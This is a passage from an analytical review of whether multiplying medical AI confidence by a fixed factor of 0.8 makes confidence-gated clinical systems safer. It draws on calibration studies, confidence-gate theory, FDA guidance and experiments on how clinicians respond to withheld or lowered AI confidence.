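At the other extreme, a very strict policy can end the automation. Kim and colleagues tested a "strictly non-negligent" policy, under which missing a cancer was unacceptable, and found that the best strategy was for the AI never to clear anybody. This still led to errors, because radiologists wrongly flagged many of the healthy patients whom the AI could have cleared.

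If a hospital can't agree on targets or costs, it could start from its staffing. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fixes the share of cases the system should answer, then looks for the range of scores to leave undecided that minimizes errors on the rest. A hospital whose doctors can review 40 of its 200 daily cases would have the system answer the other 80%. The method treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so it suits problems where that is roughly true.

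### Who should choose the number

With each of these methods, someone has to judge how bad an error is, how many errors to allow or how reliable the AI should be. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs about AI that would prescribe by itself. Utah is already piloting AI renewal of prescriptions for 192 drugs.

Two thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) would not let AI prescribe without a confidence gate that refers doubtful cases to a clinician. No option for who should set the gate won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together got 59.5%, and AI companies got 5.3%. A safety factor that a manufacturer builds into its software would be the arrangement these clinicians liked least.

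The clinicians also cared whether the confidence was calibrated. On a scale where 3 meant "about as safe as no escalation at all", they rated a calibrated system 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. They apparently thought a gate based on unreliable confidence was worse than no gate, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. However, the survey's definition of a "calibrated" mechanism described only the automatic stop and didn't explain calibration, so some respondents may have preferred the better-sounding label.

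Their preferences also depended on why the AI was unsure. If several drugs were reasonable, 71% wanted to see the options with the AI's confidence in each, and 15% wanted only the patient's data. If the patient was unlike those in the training data, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted only the data.

Although the clinicians had a threshold, only 23.5% supported AI renewals without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients. Support for new prescriptions without sign-off was 5% or less. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

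US regulators have not settled what a manufacturer must document about such thresholds. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices relies on overall accuracy, results for subgroups and model cards (short summaries of a model's design and performance). It does not require calibrated confidence for each prediction, which a gate needs. If so, a manufacturer could report good overall accuracy without showing how often the answers that pass its gate are right, or how it chose a factor of 0.8.

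That guidance, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, labeled "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of its two priority levels, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's plans for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers changes to an AI device that the manufacturer and the agency agree on in advance. A manufacturer could presumably use such a plan to propose refitting γ as new data arrive.

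The rules have become looser for software that only advises clinicians. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency no longer considers how automated the software is, including the risk that clinicians defer to it, or whether the decision is urgent. Either factor could previously have brought software under device rules. LaRocco and colleagues note that the FDA still regulates software that acts by itself.

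In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also released a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. It suggested that expectations could rise with the clinical significance of a device's task and with the device's autonomy. A system that starts treatment based on its own confidence would rank high on both. But National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and creates no current obligations.

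## What tests of medical models show

A constant factor can correct a model's confidence only if the model is overconfident by about the same proportion at every confidence level. None of the studies in this section multiplied a medical model's confidence by a fixed number. The closest ablation, Hu's, removed a multiplier that varied from case to case and usually exceeded one. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a fixed correction. They fitted temperature scaling on one hospital's images and applied it unchanged to another's.

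The studies report how confidence related to accuracy, which is enough to estimate what effect multiplying confidence by 0.8 would have had. These estimates are inferences from the published figures and don't appear in the studies.

### Overconfident on some scans, underconfident on others

In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three models of different designs to outline liver tumours on CT scans. They trained all three on scans from the same 103 patients, who had been treated for liver cancer. They then ran the models, without adjustment, on two public collections, LiTS (118 patients) and 3D-IRCADb (15 patients).

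Two of the models, ResEnc-M and U-Mamba, were overconfident on LiTS across the whole range of probabilities, meaning that voxels (small blocks of the scan) were tumour less often than the models predicted. On 3D-IRCADb, the same two models were underconfident over most of the range. Expected calibration error was about 0.22 on LiTS and 0.14 to 0.15 on 3D-IRCADb, but these figures don't show the reversal because the measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

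A factor of 0.8 would have moved the probabilities in the right direction on LiTS and in the wrong direction on 3D-IRCADb. (Fifteen patients is a small sample, so the size of the underconfidence is uncertain.)

The third model, SwinUNETR, was overconfident on both collections, but multiplying its probabilities by a constant would not have fixed this either. On 3D-IRCADb, about 6% of voxels were tumour whether the model gave them a probability of 0.05 or 0.90. Correcting these probabilities would mean multiplying 0.90 by about 0.07 and 0.05 by 1.2. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers 0.90 to 0.72, which is still 12 times too high.

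Underconfidence also occurs outside liver scans. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, used a signed measure of calibration on 13 image classifiers and found that nine were underconfident on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. They also found that calibration methods designed for overconfident models can make underconfidence worse. Their tests weren't medical, and language models that answer medical questions mostly seem to be overconfident. But a designer who picks a factor of 0.8 before measuring the model's calibration is assuming that the model is overconfident.

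The output format also affects calibration. Tang and Chen trained two versions of one medical model on the same images. One wrote its answer as text, and the other assigned a probability to each option in a list. In three of four types of task, the second version's reliability error, a measure of miscalibration, was 9 to 126 times lower, with similar accuracy. The second version also got more training signal from each image, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a factor that suited the first version would probably be wrong for the second.

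### Confident errors in radiology questions

A gate can work on an overconfident model only if the model's dangerous errors have lower confidence than its correct answers. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled the wrong options that could lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. The researchers put every question to 34 openly available language models under six conditions, which gave 40,800 answers.

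Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question repeatedly. Confidence is 1 if the model picks the same option every time, and it falls as the answers spread out. They stress that this measures stability and isn't a calibrated probability.

When given only the question, the models answered correctly 73.5% of the time and made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time. Their confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. When they were also given a short explanation by clinicians who knew the answer, their rate of high-risk errors fell to 2.6%, but their confidence in those errors still averaged 85.4%, compared with 98.5% for correct answers.

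Multiplying by 0.8 would lower the two question-only averages to 75.9% and 70.2%. The gap between them would shrink from 7.1 points to 5.7. On average confidence, though, the factor does surprisingly well:

| What the models received | Accuracy | Average confidence | After multiplying by 0.8 (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 73.5% | 92.9% | 74.3% |
| Question and a report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 95.4% | 76.3% |
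| Question and as much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Question, clinicians' explanation and one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 97.3% | 77.8% |

In the first three rows, the discounted confidence is within about three points of the model's accuracy. In the last row, it is almost 15 points too low. The best-fitting constant would be between 0.75 and 0.81 for the question alone and between 0.93 and 0.96 for the last row. A hospital that gave its model better evidence would therefore have to remove most of the discount, or the system would refer many correct answers unnecessarily.

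A discount could also make the system look safer on this benchmark without changing any answers. Wind and colleagues count an error as "dangerous overconfidence" if it is high-risk and the model's confidence is at least 0.80. When the model was given only the question, 8.0% of its answers met that definition, or about two thirds of the high-risk errors. If its confidence were multiplied by 0.8, only high-risk errors where it gave the same answer every time would still count, and if it were multiplied by 0.79, none would.

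Confidence could still help rank answers even though the two averages, 0.95 and 0.88, are close, because the groups would hardly overlap if each were tightly packed around its average. But a gate of 0.80 would let through most of the high-risk errors, and more accurate models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. The errors also clustered on the same questions. On the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer, so asking a second model would often have produced the same mistake.

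A safety factor also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small language models on general-knowledge, biomedical and medical questions. One of their measures was semantic entropy, which is how much a model's repeated answers to a question vary in meaning. One model, Qwen3 4B, gave many correct and many incorrect general-knowledge answers with a semantic entropy of about zero. If a system converted those scores to a confidence of 1, a factor of 0.8 would lower them all to 0.8, and any confidence threshold would still accept all of those answers or none.

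On the biomedical questions, none of the entropy measures could bring Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% unless the system answered hardly any questions. Phillips and colleagues got below that rate by adding a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe adds information that can separate tied answers. But it needs labelled answers to learn from, and on the hardest medical questions, adding it to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its error limits.

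### When a stricter gate raises accuracy

A higher gate raises accuracy among the answered cases only if the cases it removes are less accurate than the cases it keeps. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states this as a condition on every possible pair of gates. For any lower gate a and higher gate b:

accuracy of cases between a and b ≤ accuracy of cases at b or above

Accuracy among cases that pass the lower gate is a weighted average of accuracy in the band between the two gates and accuracy above the higher gate. Removing the band raises that average if the band is less accurate than the cases above it, and lowers it if the band is more accurate. A hospital can easily check this condition, which Doku calls straightforward, by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and looking for a band that was more accurate than the cases above it.

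Doku ran this check on 10,000 hospital encounters, which a model had to assign to one of 12 care pathways:

| Confidence | Encounters | Correct pathway | Confidence after multiplying by 0.8 (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 to 0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 0.30 to 0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| 0.47 to 0.65 | 869 | 64.8% | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| 0.65 to 0.82 | 424 | 86.1% | 0.52 to 0.66 |
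| 0.82 to 1.00 | 233 | 93.9% | 0.66 to 0.80 |

Accuracy rises with each confidence band, so a stricter gate makes the answered cases more accurate. With a gate of 0.65, the hospital's system would have handled 657 encounters by itself and got about 73 wrong. A factor of 0.8 would have raised the gate to about 0.81 and sent nearly all of the 424 encounters in the second-highest band to staff for review. That would have prevented about 59 errors, but staff would also have reviewed about 365 correct answers. The stricter gate would be worthwhile if a wrong pathway does more than about seven times as much harm as a manual review.

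The model was already underconfident before the discount, though. When its confidence was between 0.65 and 0.82, it was right 86.1% of the time.

Withholding a model's least certain predictions can increase its error, as Doku found in a similar test on film recommendations. Doku trained a model on early ratings, tested it on later ones, and used the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding none. The number of ratings measures how much data the model had, not whether people's tastes have changed.

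A medical model that based its confidence on the number of similar past patients could have the same problem after the treatment or scanner changed. Discounting this confidence would make the system abstain more and could leave the remaining answers less accurate. For the films, measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among five separately trained models worked much better. Holding back the least certain 25% lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

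Confidence ranked the liver scans well. Kutlu and colleagues calculated each scan's confidence as the average probability within the area the model had marked as tumour, or zero if it had marked nothing. ResEnc-M missed the tumour completely in 28.8% of the LiTS scans. When the researchers set aside the least confident 30% of scans for a radiologist, ResEnc-M missed the tumour in only 7.2% of the rest. Much of that gain came easily, because the model had marked nothing in 22 of the 35 scans set aside. But low confidence still indicated poor results after those 22 scans were removed.

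Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, got a less encouraging result in intensive care. Their models used patient records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. The main model, MedFuse, had an AUROC of 0.739 when it answered every case. When it abstained on uncertain cases, its AUROC averaged 0.705 across possible confidence thresholds, so abstaining made it worse at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it.

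Rare conditions probably explain part of this. If few patients have a condition, nearly all of the model's most confident answers are "no", so a strict gate removes many of the patients who have it. The few patients with the condition who remain among the answered cases are mostly ones the model confidently judged to be well.

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error only from 2.08% to 1.97% and left both AUROC figures unchanged, as multiplying confidence by 0.8 would have done. Training the model to give more weight to rare conditions raised the AUROC with abstention to 0.764 but also raised calibration error to 4.88%, so a designer who looked only at calibration error would have rejected it. The gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

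Lechuga López and colleagues blame overconfidence about rare conditions, for which they report class-specific calibration errors of up to about 92 points. That figure doesn't justify discounting a model's confidence, because it covers only patients who turned out to have the condition. If 8% of all patients had the condition, a model that gave everyone a probability of 8% would be perfectly calibrated but still 92 points off for those who had it.

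A programmer could easily apply the discount at the wrong point in their gate, which uses entropy and so treats disease probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 as equally certain. Multiplying the disease probability by 0.8 before calculating the entropy would turn 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.05 into 0.04, so the system would refer more of its positive findings and clear more patients by itself.

### Moving a correction to another hospital

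Developers have usually tuned the medical AI a hospital buys on patients from elsewhere. The difference between the data a model was tuned on and the data it is used on is called *distribution shift*, and it can change both how well the model ranks cases and how confident it is.

Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), using 191,027 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They fitted a separate temperature for each network and condition on 202 other CheXpert images. They then applied those temperatures to images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system, using 1,816 images for pneumothorax and 1,702 for effusion.

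All four temperatures came out below 1, because both networks were underconfident on the CheXpert images. The correction therefore raised confidence, including on the errors the networks made at the second hospital:

| Network and condition | Fitted temperature | Average confidence on errors | After temperature scaling | After multiplying by 0.8 instead (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
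| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.666 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.764 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.702 | 0.741 | 0.562 |

The correction didn't help calibration at the second hospital. Expected calibration error changed by at most 0.006 and rose in two of the four cases. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that confidence on errors rose in all four cases, but this is less informative because temperatures below 1 were bound to raise it.

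The last column supports a discount in one respect: a rule that can only lower confidence would never have made the errors look more certain. But it would also have lowered confidence in the correct answers, and for pneumothorax the published figures show that 0.8 is much too low. ResNet's Brier score was 0.049, and its errors had an average confidence of 0.833. An error at that confidence adds 0.833², or about 0.69, to the sum behind the Brier score, so errors can't have made up more than about 7% of the answers (0.049/0.69). At least 93% of the answers were right, yet no discounted confidence can exceed 0.80. The discount would have taken the network from nearly calibrated, with an error of 0.022, to at least 13 points underconfident.

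The same network's confidence can also need lowering for one answer and not for the other. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 images to which DenseNet had given a pneumothorax probability of at least 0.9, and only 18 of those patients had a pneumothorax. If those were all the images in that range, DenseNet's most confident positive answers were right 69% of the time, and a factor of 0.8 would have lowered their confidence slightly too little. By the same Brier calculation, at least 90% of all DenseNet's pneumothorax answers were right, and most of them must have been "no pneumothorax". The factor would have lowered the confidence of those negative answers far too much.

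Maps of the image areas that influenced DenseNet suggest why it made these errors. The upper right lung influenced it most in 15 of the 18 correct cases, and the maps for the 8 wrong ones looked the same. Zhang and colleagues think it had learned where a pneumothorax tends to appear in the CheXpert images. DenseNet's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.935 on CheXpert to 0.810 at the second hospital.

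Gates can travel badly as well. Kutlu and colleagues chose a gate for each liver model that let it answer about 70% of the 3D-IRCADb scans, then used the same gate on LiTS:

| Model | Gate | Coverage on LiTS | Gate with a factor of 0.8 (inferred) | Coverage with a factor of 0.8 (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResEnc-M | 0.548 | 78.0% | 0.685 | 66% to 78% |
| U-Mamba | 0.104 | 83.1% | 0.130 | 70% to 83% |
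| SwinUNETR | 0.802 | 40.7% | 1.003 | 0% |

(The inferred ranges use each model's coverage at a second, higher gate that Kutlu and colleagues also tested.)

Discounting ResEnc-M's confidence might have been a reasonable trade-off. At the original gate, the model answered 92 scans and missed the tumour completely in 10 of them. At the higher published gate of 0.736, it answered 78 and missed the tumour completely in 4. Multiplying its confidence by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the gate to a level between these two, so it would have prevented at most 6 complete misses and sent at most 14 more scans to a radiologist.

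The same factor would have moved U-Mamba's gate by less than 0.03, but it would have shut the SwinUNETR system down because that gate was just above 0.8. Shutting it down might have been wise, since SwinUNETR was the least accurate of the three on LiTS, but that would have been a coincidence.

### Models that answer when they should abstain

Some designs have no numerical gate and let the model decide whether to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this with 2,007 medical exam questions. They had a language model remove the fact most needed to answer each question, and added "abstain" to the answer options.

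Human reviewers judged a sample of 49 of these questions and thought a clinician would hold back on 38. The tested models, from the Qwen family, answered 33 of those 38, although the reviewers wanted more information. The models abstained on 2 of the other 11. The sample is small, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Multiplying the probability of every option by 0.8, including "abstain", would have left the top option unchanged, so the models would still have abstained on 5 of the 38. A separate confidence threshold could have made them abstain more often, but only if confidence fell when the crucial fact was missing. Across the models in the study, removing that fact increased uncertainty only a little, and much less than adding the option to abstain did. Multiplying by 0.8 would have lowered confidence on the complete and the incomplete questions by the same proportion.

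Newer models also differ widely in how readily they act. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on the same 50 synthetic patients, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence. At each of these 200 points, the model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or refer the patient to a clinician. The three models did not all choose the same action at 137 of the 200 points.

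Given all of the evidence, Gemini made a diagnosis for 92% of the patients. For half of them, Qwen asked for more information, although it already had everything available. These models chose an action without reporting a confidence, so there was no number to multiply. If a designer asked them for one, a factor of 0.8 would be too weak to correct a model that diagnoses too early, and it would make a model that already asks too often ask even more often.

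Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's behaviour with its behaviour in a simpler version of the test, where it could only diagnose or abstain. With the option to ask, Qwen made fewer wrong diagnoses but also fewer right ones. However, the option distinguishes patients who need one more test result from those who need a doctor, while a confidence gate that refers by default sends both groups to a doctor.

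### The best case for a factor of 0.8

The rule works best for a model that ranks cases well and is overconfident by the same proportion throughout. None of the tests above found both. With the radiology questions alone, the overconfidence was on average about the right size for the rule to correct, but confidence was nearly as high for dangerous errors as for correct answers. In Doku's hospital data, the ranking was good, but there was no general overconfidence to correct.

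Imagine a model that does meet both conditions, so that its true accuracy is always 0.8 times its stated confidence. It concludes that 300 patients have a blood clot:

| Stated confidence | Patients | With a clot | Confidence after multiplying by 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 76 | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 68 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The hospital again counts an unneeded treatment as 7 units of harm and a missed clot as 3, so its treatment threshold is 0.70. The system treats all 300 patients without the discount and only the first 100 with it. Treating the other 200 would cause 504 units of harm, because 72 of them have no clot, while leaving them untreated causes 384, because 128 do. The discount therefore prevents 120 units of harm, even though the default action is no treatment. If a clinician can review those 200 patients promptly, and each review counts as 1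 unit of harm, the discount prevents 304 units.

A model whose confidence must be multiplied by 0.8 throughout is right at most 80% of the time, even when it states a confidence of 1. If prompt review is available, the system should treat a patient by itself only when the chance of a clot is at least 0.857, so this model is not reliable enough to treat anyone by itself in this hospital. Treating the first 100 patients results in a loss of 24 × 7 = 168 units, compared with 100 for referring them. A model that needed a factor of only 0.95 could be reliable enough for patients to whom it assigned a confidence of about 0.90 or more.

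## What clinicians do when confidence is lowered or withheld

The loss figures for referral in the clot example assume that doctors handle referred cases as well as they would if the hospital had no AI. Experiments give some reason to doubt this.

If the discounted confidence falls below the threshold, the system may withhold its answer, so the clinician learns only that it abstained. If the system only advises, the clinician may see the answer with a lower number beside it, such as 0.72 instead of 0.90. None of the studies below multiplied confidence by a constant, but one, in which lay people judged photographs, came close to doing so.

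### When the system gives no answer

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which usually results from pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease), alone or together. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100 and predicted that it was present if the score was 50 or more.

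Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that abstained on some conditions. Where it abstained, clinicians read that the model "defers to you" and could still see the scores for the patient's other conditions. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm that an abstention meant neither yes nor no.

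The main results cover the 28 predictions, out of 135, on which the AI was nearly always wrong:

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | Unneeded treatments given (false positives) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the AI abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

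The second row shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Abstention got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians left out 42 when the AI abstained and 31 when there was no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. (The rise in false negatives was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not.)

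Researchers usually estimate the value of abstention without an experiment like this. They collect the AI's answers and clinicians' unaided answers to the same cases, then count the clinician's answer wherever the AI would have abstained. For these 28 predictions, that method would have given an accuracy of 62% and a false-negative rate of 31%, so it would not have shown any of the increase in undertreatment. It assumes that clinicians who have just read that the AI is leaving a decision to them will decide as they would without the AI. Lehner and Yeo's simulation of cancer scans makes the same assumption.

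In the clot example, referring 100 patients with a 0.75 probability of a clot gave a loss of 100 units. Suppose abstention makes doctors miss an extra 11% of clots, as it did with treatments for respiratory failure. Missing about 8 more of the 75 clots, at 3 units each, would raise the loss to about 125 units. Referral would still be better than treating everybody, which would lose 175 units. But the confidence at which the system should treat without a referral would fall from 0.857 to about 0.82, which is an argument for a slightly less strict gate.

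#### What a real gate would withhold

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide where the AI would abstain, and they let about 11% of the withheld predictions be correct. They did this to separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the abstention method. No confidence gate can select errors that well. In the earlier example, a factor of 0.8 withheld three correct predictions for every wrong one. A gate also lets confident errors through, and the clinicians in this study did worst when they saw the AI's errors, so a real gate would probably help them less than the study's abstentions did.

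The researchers suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the check at the start. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than the one without. This second effect could happen only because the AI showed scores for some of a patient's conditions and not others. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in wildlife conservation, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and abstention limited the harm from wrong predictions. A system that looks only for blood clots might therefore cause less undertreatment than one that scores three conditions.

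Experience with decision-support tools may help too. Among the 78 clinicians who had used them, abstention brought accuracy back to 61%, the same as without AI, and false negatives were only 2 points higher. Among the 181 who hadn't, abstention raised accuracy only from 52% to 55%, compared with 64% without AI, and false negatives were 13 points higher than without AI. Training might therefore reduce the problem. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between such groups.

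These clinicians at least knew that the AI had abstained. *Just how sure are you?* suggests suppressing doubtful recommendations, and a designer might do this without notifying the clinician. The clinician then couldn't tell a withheld warning from a scan on which the system found nothing, which would make it even easier to read silence as "no". A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

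### When the clinician sees a lower number

The study closest to a test of a discount comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people which of three US cities a photograph showed. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the average confidence on the screen differed:

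| Average confidence shown | How often participants adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Going from 70% to 60% is like applying a factor of about 0.86, and it cost participants nearly half the benefit of the AI. Going from 80% to 70% is like applying a factor of 0.875, and it raised the benefit by about two thirds. Almost the same discount was therefore harmful for a calibrated AI and useful for an overconfident one. (The researchers set individual confidence values within 15 points of each group's average and didn't multiply anything, so the comparison with a factor is approximate.)

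Showing confidence 10 points too low was about as bad as showing it 10 points too high. That counts against the idea that underconfidence is the safer error, at least for a number that people read. But the score treated all wrong answers as equally bad, and the errors, such as mistaking Chicago for New York, were not life-threatening. Li and colleagues think that people may behave more conservatively in medicine.

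In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that followed a script and was right on 10 of them. In a pilot, people solved only about 26% of such puzzles by themselves. The AI labelled its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. A label counted as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and as miscalibrated if it was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones.

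This result is weaker evidence against a discount than it may appear, because the miscalibrated labels were "high" on wrong answers and "low" on right ones. That reverses the ranking, which a constant factor can't do.

A more relevant result is how people treated right advice that carried a low label. Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds that people with a wrong first answer rejected correct advice with the odds that they accepted it, so a value above 1 means rejection was more common. They did the same for people who had a right first answer and received wrong advice, comparing the odds of giving in with the odds of holding firm:

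| Label on the advice | Rejecting correct advice | Giving in to wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Low | 5.96 | 0.14 |

Low confidence protected people from wrong advice, but it also led them to reject much more of the correct advice. Medium confidence protected them at least as well, and they rejected far less of the correct advice. This suggests a small reduction in confidence might provide most of the protection, but the evidence is weak. Only five puzzles had a medium label, everybody saw the same puzzles in the same order, and some of the differences may come from the puzzles themselves.

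Clinicians also seem to respond to the confidence score itself. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. High scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. With low scores, they trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to diagnose.

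A discount should make clinicians read more slowly and sceptically when the AI is wrong. But a constant factor lowers the confidence shown for every image, so clinicians might also slow down on the ones the AI gets right. Rezaeian and colleagues' results can't show how much time that would add. Their model was probably less confident about harder images, and that difficulty would explain some of the delay.

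### When overstated confidence helps

In some experiments, people made better decisions when the AI seemed more confident than it should have been. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew that. (It was really the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI.)

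In an initial round, participants left their answers unchanged about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a model of when people change their minds, then searched for the confidence values that would make the final answers most accurate. The resulting values were exaggerated, and even advice that was barely better than a coin toss appeared with substantial confidence.

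They then recruited new participants and randomly showed each one either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the United States. In a British group that did two of the tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

Li and colleagues found the opposite, that an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The results probably differ because of how much more accurate the advice was than the people receiving it. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. In Li and colleagues' study, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so following it more often gains people little and leads them to repeat its mistakes.

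By the same reasoning, understating confidence can help people who follow poor advice too readily. Vodrahalli and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows for this. In it, the best displayed confidence can be too high or too low, depending on the user. A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians trust the AI too much or too little, and studies of clinicians have found both:

- Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* rarely followed the AI. When they were wrong and it was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). When they were right and it was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.
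- In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a test of an AI for eye disease, trainees who disagreed with the AI changed their decision 75% of the time, and experts 43%.
- Clinicians diagnosing autism in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't.

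Ten of the 57 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also reported effects such as over-reliance and automation bias, while others reported low trust and dismissed alerts. Lowering the AI's confidence might help the eye trainees but would almost certainly make things worse for the dermatologists. Even within one hospital, the same factor could lower confidence too much for a consultant and too little for a trainee.

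Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test clinicians, and they don't recommend their method for practice. They agree with the objection that "the AI can mislead the user" in their experiments. That objection also applies to understated confidence.

### Fitting the number to the user's own judgement

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can lead a sensible user astray. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for users who combine the AI's confidence with their own. The problem is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a doctor's suspicion of a clot is either low or high, the AI's probability is either 0.4 or 0.6, and all four combinations are equally common. The cells give the share of patients who have a clot:

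| | AI gives 0.4 | AI gives 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's suspicion is low | 10% | 70% |
| Doctor's suspicion is high | 70% | 50% |

The AI is calibrated, because the columns average 40% and 60%. The rows do too, so the doctor's suspicion is also informative. But when the doctor is suspicious, the higher number from the AI goes with a *lower* chance of a clot. If the hospital treats at 60% or above, a suspicious doctor should treat when the AI gives 0.4 and hold off when it gives 0.6. No reasonable doctor would guess this, so anyone who treats at 0.4 will also treat at 0.6.

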